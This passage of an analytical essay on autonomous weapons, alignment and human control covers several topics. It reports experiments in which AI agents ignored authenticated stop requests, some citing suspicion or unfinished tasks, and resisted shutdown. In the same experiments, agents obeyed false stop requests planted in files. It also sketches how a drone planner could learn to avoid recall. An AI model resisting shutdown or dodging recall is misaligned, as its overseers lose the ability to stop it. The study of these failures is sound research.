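*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current AI models by inserting a request to stop into records of half-finished computer tasks. Agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their trusted operator. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The worst result was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Some agents confirmed the signature but kept working. When agents gave a reason, they often said that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first or that they had nearly finished.

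The results without a signature check are more relevant to a radio link. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's failure rate rose to 47.5%, and Anthropic's Fable 5's from zero to 23%. Biyani and colleagues then planted false stop requests in files that the agents read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had ignored only 4% of the genuine requests, obeyed 26 of the 32 planted ones, while Fable 5 obeyed one. An enemy could recall a drone that obeys every recall signal, but making the drone distrust unfamiliar signals may lead it to ignore its own commander. Authentication considerably reduces the problem, though it did not bring every model's failure rate to zero.

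Thorstad doubts that evidence of this kind supports fears of catastrophe. In an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable of thirteen models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time while working on maths problems. Telling them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less in two of the three. Researchers at DeepMind found that clearer instructions removed the resistance in the models they tried. Thorstad also thinks the theory neglects what people convey by making a request. His dog drops foul things it wants to eat when told to, and he thinks a machine with any concern for people's wishes should likewise treat an urgent order to stop as a sign of danger.

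This is a fair reading of the experiments, none of which involved a weapon. Much of the disobedience looks like confusion about who is giving the instructions, or a tendency to keep going until the task is finished, and need not involve any attempt to survive. But a commander trying to recall a drone would care less about why it disobeyed than about whether it turned back.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests training agents to have no preference about how long they run, which removes a reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad objects that a machine can often do more good by running longer. Weapons raise a further problem, since a drone indifferent to how long it flies might have little reason to avoid being shot down.

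### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to make "meaningful human control" precise, in terms that alignment researchers would partly recognise. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for it.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts those reasons depend on. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature and not with the humidity. The condition also covers cases that have not happened, so a recognition model tracks radars only if it would still find one on overgrown ground and still reject a lorry on freshly cleared ground.

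Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that told wolves from huskies. It seemed to do well until researchers found that it relied on snow, which appeared in the training pictures of wolves but not in those of huskies. An alignment researcher would say the program had learned a proxy. Tracking is in this respect very close to alignment, and the two ideas call for similar tests.

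Unlike alignment, tracking applies to the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines, so an air force can improve it without changing the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists a separate lane. Keeping the drones away from towns likewise changes where the machine operates, as do most of the Geneva measures.

*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two conditions. She must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and she must understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. For example, the engineers might know that the recognition model is unreliable on cleared ground but assume that the commander will allow for it, while the commander accepts responsibility for the mission but thinks the model is better than it is. Each meets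 only one condition, so tracing fails, even though everyone acted in good faith and the organisation as a whole had all the information.

Alignment research has no close counterpart to tracing. Its central question is whether a system will do what people intend, and a system could do so perfectly while nobody understood it or expected to answer for it. Devitt gives the example of an arrow with stabilisers that correct its flight after it leaves the bow. The arrow goes where the archer intends without being under the archer's control. Research into what a network has learned could supply some of the understanding that tracing needs, but it can't put anyone in charge. The Singapore agenda's companion report on AI agents comes closer, with principles of traceable identity, auditability and human oversight. Traceable identity lets an investigator link an action to the agent that took it, but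 someone still has to connect the agent to a person who knew enough to have prevented the harm. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a condition that military lawyers would find familiar, that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

### Four versions of the radar mission

A mission can go wrong even when an aligned system is used under a lawful order. In this example, the recognition model detects air-defence radars by their own features, the planner accepts recall, and the commander has chosen an area where she has good reason to expect no civilians. This is what both communities want. Civilians could still be harmed if a family has camped beside a radar since the last satellite pass and nobody built the model to look for people. The system would be doing what its designers intended. The commander had to judge before launch whether the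 strike was worth the risk.

A misaligned system can carry out a lawful order. Suppose the commander makes the same careful choices, but the model has learned to detect freshly cleared ground instead of the intended target, and a drone destroys a building site. IHL generally judges a commander on the information reasonably available to her at the time, so she may have broken no rule. Tracking has failed, and tracing may have failed too if no one person knew about the weakness and felt responsible for it. This is the case a legal approach is most likely to miss, because the proxy may work for many missions before it fails, and every document can be in order.

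*An aligned system under an unlawful order.* Now the commander wants to destroy the radar at the civilian airport, which she knows serves only passenger flights. She has engineers add that type of radar to the target profile. The drones find and destroy it, and no test of the model would reveal a fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law. They conclude that this use satisfies both tracking and tracing, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons and the crime can be traced to her. In their account, control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good.

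That verdict is a little awkward, because tracking is supposed to concern the *relevant* moral reasons, and they say that for self-driving cars, public traffic rules should count ahead of a driver's own interpretation of them. If the law of war has the same standing, a weapon that carries out an unlawful attack has tracked the wrong reasons. They leave open whose reasons should count, and alignment researchers face the same open question about whom a system is aligned to. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the developer, the organisation using a system, its operator and its end user may all have claims on its behaviour, and that ranking them is partly a question of governance. It also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. Nobody yet knows how to reliably build a corrigible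 agent that isn't also submissive.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its general-access models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the model not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on it, for instance by telling it to stop. They add that this does not mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic, and that some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit the document. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people prefer simply training models to obey orders, because they fear that a model with long-term goals might decide to subvert human oversight for the greater good.

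For weapons, the two fears can be partly separated. A drone that may refuse to strike but must always obey an order to stop would be useless for some crimes, and its operators could still recall it. But refusing the right orders takes knowledge. To recognise the airport order as unlawful, the drone would need to know what the radar serves. An enemy could also exploit a cautious drone by parking ambulances next to its own launchers. If the drone refuses by mistake, pilots who were relying on the gap in the defences can die.

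In the case of a misaligned system under an unlawful order, the commander orders the attack on the airport, but the drones hit the building site instead. She remains answerable for the crime she intended, though she could plausibly say that she never meant to destroy the building site. Correcting the model's alignment would make matters worse in one respect, because the drones would then strike the airport.

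### Whether a narrow machine can have the wrong goal

A weapons engineer might object that most of this is irrelevant to the machines that armies buy. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses an old three-level scale of autonomy. A system at the lowest level achieves objectives that people set, one at the middle level adapts to its surroundings, and only one at the top level develops its own objectives. The radar drones reach the middle level at most. A recognition model sorts sensor readings into classes, and it seems odd to say that it wants anything.

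The objection is right about the language, and it rules out the more dramatic scenarios, but it doesn't rule out the problem of proxies. Neither the boat-racing program nor the wolf detector was a general intelligence. The wolf detector had no plans and no concept of a wolf. It went wrong because snow predicted the answer in its training pictures. The researchers had picked those pictures deliberately to produce the fault, so the example shows how easily it can happen, not how often it does.

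A drone's planner might learn to avoid recall even if nothing in it represents what a recall is. If a recall in simulation ends the mission early and so lowers the score, and recalls don't reach drones flying behind a ridge, then routes behind the ridge will score better on average and training will favour them. Engineers can prevent this fairly easily if they think of it, for example by not counting a recalled mission against the score. Misleading an operator is harder, because it would normally require some representation of what she believes. A radar-hunting drone probably has no such representation, but a general-purpose language model that helps to plan its mission might.

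## The forums, mandates and careers that keep the two apart

If a recognition model can learn to detect cleared ground instead of radars, weapons lawyers and alignment researchers have an obvious reason to talk. It is surprisingly hard to establish how rarely they do.

### How far apart the fields are

Nobody seems to have counted how often people who study alignment and people who study the regulation of autonomous weapons cite each other or write together. The closest comparison is with AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased hiring software. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to search about 102,000 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 6,442 on ethics or on AI safety, which includes alignment, and traced who had written with whom. Among authors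 with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields.

The size of the gap depends on how the papers are labelled. Roytburg and Miller class 51% of those authors as mixed, which suggests that the two groups overlap considerably. *Whose Safety?* (2026) re-sorted 4,317 of the papers they studied under a narrower definition. Only 27% of those they had called safety still counted as safety, while 31% fell under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. A study of weapons and alignment would have the same problem, because weapons testers probably need research on reliability most, and people disagree about whether it belongs to alignment.

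Safety and ethics researchers at least submit to the same conferences. People who work on autonomous weapons mostly write for law reviews, think tanks and UN meetings, so they are probably more separated from alignment researchers than ethics researchers are, though this is a guess by analogy.

The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, shows the same separation. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, so it leaves out most targeting software. The second edition, from February 2026, discusses biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but has no chapter on autonomous weapons.

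The split is less clear among those who attend the talks in Geneva. Governments mostly send diplomats, lawyers and officers. Acheson (2026) explains in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the observers are states outside the convention, international organisations and civil-society groups. Some of the civil-society groups have always included scientists. Roboticists and philosophers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, years before the talks began.

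Some of the alignment field's concerns come up in the Geneva talks without its researchers taking part. Acheson reports that at an online consultation in January 2026, a few observers pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after each modification. One delegation asked for effective oversight of the weapons' development and supply chains. An alignment researcher would probably have said much the same, and might also have explained how to tell whether an update had changed what the model searches for.

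### People who work in both

Stuart Russell, one of the researchers who developed the off-switch game, spoke to the diplomats in Geneva as an invited expert in 2015. Two years later he helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones find and kill selected people. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit that released the film, also works in both fields. In 2015 it funded some of the first AI safety grants and published an open letter against autonomous weapons that thousands of AI researchers signed.

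The institute still works on both issues. In September 2026 it cosponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the ICRC, the UN human rights office and The Elders, a group of former leaders. At the forum, ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). When the November conference put off that decision, the institute responded with *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), whose headline adds "We must take the issue elsewhere."

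Russell and the institute have mostly brought a warning and a demand for a ban to Geneva, rather than the methods of alignment research, such as experiments on what a trained model has learned or whether it accepts a recall.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues come closer to doing that. They want extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria: it needs machine learning to function, in ways that create risks specific to AI, and the machine learning contributes to decisions about lethal force. The radar drones meet both criteria, but the Harpy does not because it follows a simple rule. A decision-support system can meet both even if a person approves every strike, so their criteria would cover cases that the Geneva definition leaves out. They also propose a voluntary consortium of states to set testing standards, which would be revised as the technology changes.

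Three of the five authors work in neurobiology at Harvard, one at its school of government and one at the US Army War College. None lists an affiliation with an alignment team. They put measured performance ahead of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because interpretability methods for complex models remain poorly standardised. Alignment researchers who worry that a model may behave differently when it detects a test would probably object to that ordering.

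### Civilian rules with a military exception

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed AI law in force. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who sells or uses them. An air force that commissions its own recognition model therefore has no duties under the Act. If it adapts a commercial product, the maker still has duties in the civilian market, but the Act does not cover the military use.

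The Act's provisions on human oversight would suit weapons fairly well. Article 14 requires high-risk civilian systems, such as some medical devices and software that sorts job applications, to be designed so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Standards bodies are turning these duties into technical specifications, which gives many engineers a reason to work out what effective oversight looks like in practice. But those engineers don't have to consider weapons operators, who might have twenty seconds to decide about a radar.

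The exemption has a respectable legal basis. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Act's preamble calls public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation with 46 members, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence, which the organisation's founding statute has kept outside its remit since 1949.

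In 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities, but limited its work to the non-military domain. The Assembly takes up military AI in a separate process, for which the ICRC wrote about decision-support systems. A finding about how models generalise could be relevant to both, but the panel's scientists have no mandate to say how it applies to military drones.

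Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, observes in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* (2020) that civilian institutions deliberately leave out military issues because it is easier to reach agreement without them. He objects that this excludes the questions of national power that would matter most in a dangerous race to build advanced AI.

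### Meetings for diplomats

European and UN rule-makers can say that autonomous weapons have their own forum. The GGE's mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Drafters therefore look for language nobody objects to. In March 2026, Belgium's delegation complained that the group risked going on a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs (Varella, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, 2026).

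This procedure makes it hard to introduce new technical ideas. Some delegations opposed even the term "human control" because existing IHL texts do not contain it, and the United States suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan answered that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, not whether its wording has appeared before. A delegate who proposed a rule about corrigibility or distribution shift (a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and those it meets in use) would need Pakistan's argument to prevail each time another delegation raised the same objection.

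Outsiders also lose access when the drafting becomes serious. In March, Varella reports, the group held informal consultations on two evenings without civil society, and the decisive session in September was closed too. Before the November conference, Russia wanted to confine observers to a single slot at the end of the day and require them to speak "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted an assurance that the slot would end if any party reported a breach. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU*, explains that the real target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and often uses its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine, but the condition would also have applied to a computer scientist attending as an observer.

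The importance of closed meetings is easy to overstate, because a government can put anyone it likes on its delegation, including an alignment researcher, and much of what happens in the meetings has little to do with technology. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written from a pro-treaty point of view, describes a dispute on the last night in November to which an expert on how models generalise would have had nothing to add. At around two in the morning, the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

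Such an expert can contribute earlier, while delegates are still discussing what testing should involve or which changes to a weapon require a new review. At that stage, access is less of an obstacle than having to spend a week at a meeting in Geneva that may end with the expert's contribution being deleted.

### Secrecy, money and jobs

Alignment research depends on publication. When Biyani and colleagues report that an open-weight model did not stop when asked, a sceptic can download the model and test it. An air force that discovered its recognition model relied on cleared ground to identify radars would have good reason to keep this secret, because an enemy who learned of the fault could bulldoze empty fields as decoys and leave the bushes around the real radars.

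The underlying conflict, as Aguirre describes it, is that a commander needs to predict what a weapon will do, but an enemy who can predict it can exploit it. Simple, clear rules help the commander, while flexible behaviour makes the weapon harder to exploit but also harder for its own side to understand. Civilian developers have a milder version of this problem, since publishing a chatbot's weakness may help people misuse it. These developers can usually fix the weakness before publishing it, whereas a military may not know for years whether an adversary has noticed a weakness in its weapon.

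Classified work also carries risks for researchers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a university laboratory that takes classified money may lose the freedom to publish or to collaborate abroad, and that civilian scientists can end up working on military programmes without clear disclosure or a way to opt out. They also think universities, commercial laboratories and even individual researchers could become lawful targets. The law of war permits attacks on civilian objects that make an effective contribution to military action, and it is unsettled how this rule applies to models, data and computing centres with both civilian and military users.

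Their answer to the secrecy problem is that governments could agree on common standards and then test their weapons with their own staff, without revealing sensitive details. This would let governments apply alignment methods to weapons, but the researchers who develop those methods might never learn the results. Researchers improve a method by finding out where it failed, and a government that discovers such a failure in a classified system may be unable to tell them.

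The evidence on money and careers is thinner. Roytburg and Miller trace much of the direction of AI safety research to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort and money do the most good and has often prioritised risks to humanity's survival. AI companies employ many AI safety researchers. The people who follow the Geneva talks work for ministries, humanitarian organisations or groups like Laura Varella's employer. Varella trained in human rights law and worked with NGOs in Brazil before reporting on the talks. A young machine-learning researcher gets a job by publishing at machine-learning conferences, and a working paper for the GGE would probably count for little. That seems a plausible reason to stay away, though nobody appears to have surveyed either group about it.

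### Whether the other problem matters

Some people in each field have considered the other's problem and decided it is not worth their time. Aguirre wrote his post because he had the impression that parts of the effective altruism movement doubted the importance of autonomous weapons, although he had not seen anyone make the argument in detail. Bogosian, a member of the movement, had already made part of that argument in writing. His *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* responds to the 2017 appeal in which Elon Musk and more than a hundred others asked the UN for a ban, and argues that effective altruists should not devote their efforts to that goal.

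Much of the doubt concerns scale. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* identifies conditions under which autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk. Drones would have to become very cheap, perhaps under a dollar each, while defences lagged. Militaries would have to want swarms as a strategic weapon that can kill civilians. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, would have to arrive late compared with progress in narrower AI and manufacturing. The paper concludes that swarms alone are unlikely to threaten human survival. The AGI condition probably explains much of the indifference, because someone who expects AGI within a few years will think the drones hardly have time to matter.

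Four researchers, three of whom also wrote the 2025 paper on military AI, gave the opposite reason in 2024. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* argues that these weapons deserve attention because the danger they pose is nearer than that of superintelligence and depends on fewer assumptions about future technology. The weapons also make it politically easier to start a war, because they put fewer soldiers at risk.

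Aguirre answers the sceptics in their own terms, by estimating deaths. He supposes that small anti-personnel drones could cost $100 each and that half of them would fail, so each death would cost $200. He doubles that to allow for delivery. At $400 a death, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million, which he compares with a nuclear strike on a major city. His estimate leaves out any response by defenders, and sceptics reply that short range, noise and people staying indoors would severely limit such an attack.

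His argument about escalation does not depend on cheap drones. Suppose a war would kill *N* soldiers and has a probability *p* of growing into a nuclear war that kills *M* people. Replacing the soldiers with machines saves the *N* lives but raises the probability to *q*. The machines then cost more lives than they save, on average, whenever

(*q* − *p*) × *M* > *N*.

If autonomous weapons saved the lives of 50,000 soldiers, but a nuclear war would kill a billion people, then raising the probability of that war by more than one in 20,000 would cause more expected deaths than the weapons prevented. Aguirre expects the probability to rise because weapons built to fight other weapons would react to each other too quickly and unpredictably for people to step in.

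If a clash between drones were slightly less likely to escalate, because it left no dead soldiers to avenge, the same formula would strongly favour building them. The conclusion depends on whether *q* is larger or smaller than *p*, and nobody has much evidence about that. Aguirre's reason for thinking *q* is larger seems the better one for fast-moving clashes between major powers, but the sceptics may be right about a drone shot down over a border.

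Aguirre's argument most specific to alignment is that controlling autonomous weapons is a rehearsal for controlling AGI. Governments that want to control AGI will have to cooperate with rivals, in fields full of secrets, over systems that may behave unpredictably, and autonomous weapons already raise all of these difficulties. He adds that early versions of both technologies are dangerous because they are incompetent and later ones because they are competent. Sceptics doubt that the lesson would carry over, and ask what the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines has taught anyone about AGI. The November conference, which ended without a mandate to negotiate, gives them some support. Still, that failure suggests that anyone who hopes to govern advanced AI by treaty should avoid a forum in which one government can stop the meeting.

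Some alignment researchers also fear alienating defence ministries. They may one day need a ministry to believe a warning about loss of control, and campaigning against its weapons first could make that harder. Like much of the scepticism that Aguirre set out to answer, this fear comes up more often in conversation than in print. It is a reason only to avoid campaigning, since a researcher who offered a ministry better tests for its recognition models would be more likely to gain its trust.

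Some disarmament advocates, for their part, see talk of future AI as a distraction. AI ethicists have developed this complaint further. As Roytburg and Miller summarise it, a preoccupation with unlikely catastrophes draws talent and money away from harms that are already happening, mostly to marginalised people, and postpones justice until someone has dealt with the speculative risks. This argument understandably appeals to people who follow the weapons talks. Varella writes of innocent people "already paying the price" in Iran and Gaza, and bases her case for a treaty on what AI is doing now.

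The complaint is strongest against work that concerns only future systems, and weaker against research on why a trained model picks out the wrong object, which would be useful in both fields this year. It is also unclear whether attention to one problem reduces attention to the other. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned on both for more than a decade, which shows that an organisation can do so, but not that most would.

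### The case for staying apart

The separation may be a sensible division of labour. Most autonomous weapons in service follow fairly simple rules, and lawyers can deal with a landmine or a ship's gun without any theory of how neural networks generalise. Alignment researchers have no special expertise in weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. The UN's scientific panel might also not have been created if its remit had included defence, since some governments in Geneva object even to the word "control".

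Simmons-Edler and colleagues want AI researchers to take part in the policy debate, but they also recommend that universities and companies keep civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and funding apart, and that they protect students from drifting into classified work. These positions are compatible because researchers can advise on how to test a weapon without joining the laboratory that builds it.

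A division of labour between the two fields needs someone to pass results from one to the other. A structural engineer need not be a metallurgist, because someone else tests the steel and supplies a figure for its strength. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a scientific advisory board that tells governments what new chemistry means for the treaty. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has no equivalent for AI. If researchers found that a certain kind of recognition model fails on terrain unlike that in its training images, no one at the CCW in Geneva would be responsible for turning that finding into a limit a commander could use.

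An advisory board probably would not have prevented the removal of the word "reliable" in September, but it could have proposed a definition. Governments that wanted the word removed for other reasons would then have had to state them.

The division also works only if civilian and military systems are different. That is roughly true of a recognition model trained on classified pictures of radars, but much less true of a general-purpose language model. An air force that plans strikes with a commercial model may be using the same trained network that an office uses to draft letters, with any faults that alignment researchers have already found in it.

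## Whether a person can check a machine's recommendation

Suppose the air force changes the radar mission so that an operator must approve each strike. Her screen shows a picture from the drone's camera with a confidence score and a map position, and she has twenty seconds to approve or refuse. If the recognition model has learned to detect freshly cleared ground, every picture will show freshly cleared ground, and she will have no way to tell from the screen that the ground produced the score. Plans for controlling weapons and plans for controlling AI agents often rely on somebody in her position. How much her review helps depends on what she sees, how long she has, what she knows independently of the machine, and the consequences of refusing.

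Automation bias takes two forms. A person may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the American warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

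### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

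In the first case, the software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had a second source of information, an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, and the crew fired, as the rules on self-defence allowed. But the challenge system was unreliable too. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that it had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. It also found that links between air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone".

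Commanders then tried to add a human check. Units left the software in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, mostly for the US Army, describes how this failed. Radar interference produced a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare, but the first launcher to become ready fired at once. Its interceptor flew towards the false track, searched for a target with its own seeker, and found the F-18.

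An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted, and it does seem harsh. The procedure included a human decision, but someone made it without realising that it was a decision to fire. The case illustrates the objection by Simmons-Edler and colleagues that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" often fail to reflect how systems behave in practice.

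Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts eleven engagements by American Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. The machine was more accurate than that figure suggests, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days, or about 20,000 for each mistaken engagement. The error rate per observation was lower still, because several batteries could observe the same aircraft. Enemy missiles were so rare that even a tiny error rate made mistakes a large share of the engagements. An operator who remembered that there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile would have had good reason to doubt an isolated alarm.

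According to Hawley, tests had shown that the Patriot software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operators' training did not cover this, and Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question". So the operators did not know which of the system's classifications to check.

Refusing to fire was dangerous too. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. A crew that hesitated over every alarm might have let one through. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force required units to get its specific approval before firing. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the new check took the Patriot out of the fight, though luckily there were no more missiles to shoot at.

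The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. An American general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley wants longer training on difficult cases and crews who stay in the job long enough to become good at it. He still supports automatic operation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm any human operator.

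Blaming automation bias can also understate the designers' responsibility. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) uses the Patriot and Vincennes cases to argue that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to accidents. He also cites the destroyer John McCain, which collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The US Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

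### Ten seconds to read a radar

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air-defence systems and looked closely at four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They conclude that operators have real control only if they understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and can question the system's output. All three take time or preparation, and air-defence crews often have little of either.

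One case is Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian crew shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, and headquarters had warned several times of incoming cruise missiles. According to the Iranian account, the operator sought permission from higher command but could not get through. The aircraft's speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor should all have suggested an airliner, but the crew apparently had no wider picture of the air traffic.

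It is unclear whether the machine's advice had much to do with this. Bode and Watts think the crew was probably operating the launcher manually, because airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software would not have mistaken one for the other. If so, the case shows how haste and isolation affect a reviewer, but it is weak evidence of automation bias.

They argue more broadly that decades of using such systems have made a very small human role seem acceptable, and that this unspoken standard undercuts the one diplomats are trying to write in Geneva. The examples support the first claim, but all four are disasters, so they cannot show how often crews examined a bad recommendation and rejected it.

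### What people do with wrong advice

To measure how many errors a reviewer catches, researchers have to know which recommendations are wrong, and this is easiest when they invent the recommendations.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked 135 people in a laboratory, and then 423 online, to play a drone operator. In each of twelve rounds, a participant saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. The participant then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

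Although the robot had told participants beforehand that it could make mistakes, they reversed their decisions about killing in 61.9% of cases in the laboratory and 66.7% online when it disagreed with them. Their accuracy in identifying targets fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, where it was worse than chance.

This looks like gross overtrust, but giving way may have been quite reasonable from where the participants sat. Suppose a woman who is right 72% of the time believes that the machine is right 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the machine is right and she is wrong is

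0.9 × 0.28 = 0.252,

and the chance that she is right and the machine is wrong is

0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072.

The machine would then be right in 78% of their disagreements (0.252 / 0.324), so she should follow it. Her mistake is to believe the 90%, and the participants could not test such a belief because nobody told them how earlier rounds had turned out. They could look at the returned picture for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone, so looking longer could not help much.

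The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real targeting. They suggest making people deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. Either would at least let reviewers form their own opinion before seeing the machine's recommendation, though the participants in this study had already done so.

Two related experiments used a task closer to military work. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, taught 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants then had seven or ten seconds to classify each aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from a human analyst or an algorithm, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.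 In the paper's statistical model, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time after advice from an algorithm, compared with 25% of the time for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people defer to it more than having none, but the measure counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the answer, cadets switched to the algorithm's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The trials counted apparently include those in which the algorithm was right. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues used a statistical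 model to estimate rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets had also answered 77% of practice questions correctly, against 52% for the public, but the gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

This result is encouraging, and evidence from future officers is rare. The result does not show that military training caused the difference, because cadets differ from the public in many other ways and the two surveys took place three years apart.

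The study's other main finding is less secure. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. They say they counted only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and an algorithm gave advice in four of the nine conditions, which would produce about 524 trials whether or not the algorithm contradicted the cadet. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they probably included many trials in which the cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

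### What newspapers reported about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The outlets reported that early in the war in Gaza, the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the investigation, the main check was whether the target was male, and the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

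The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal requirements. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think the early account that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. In their reading, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

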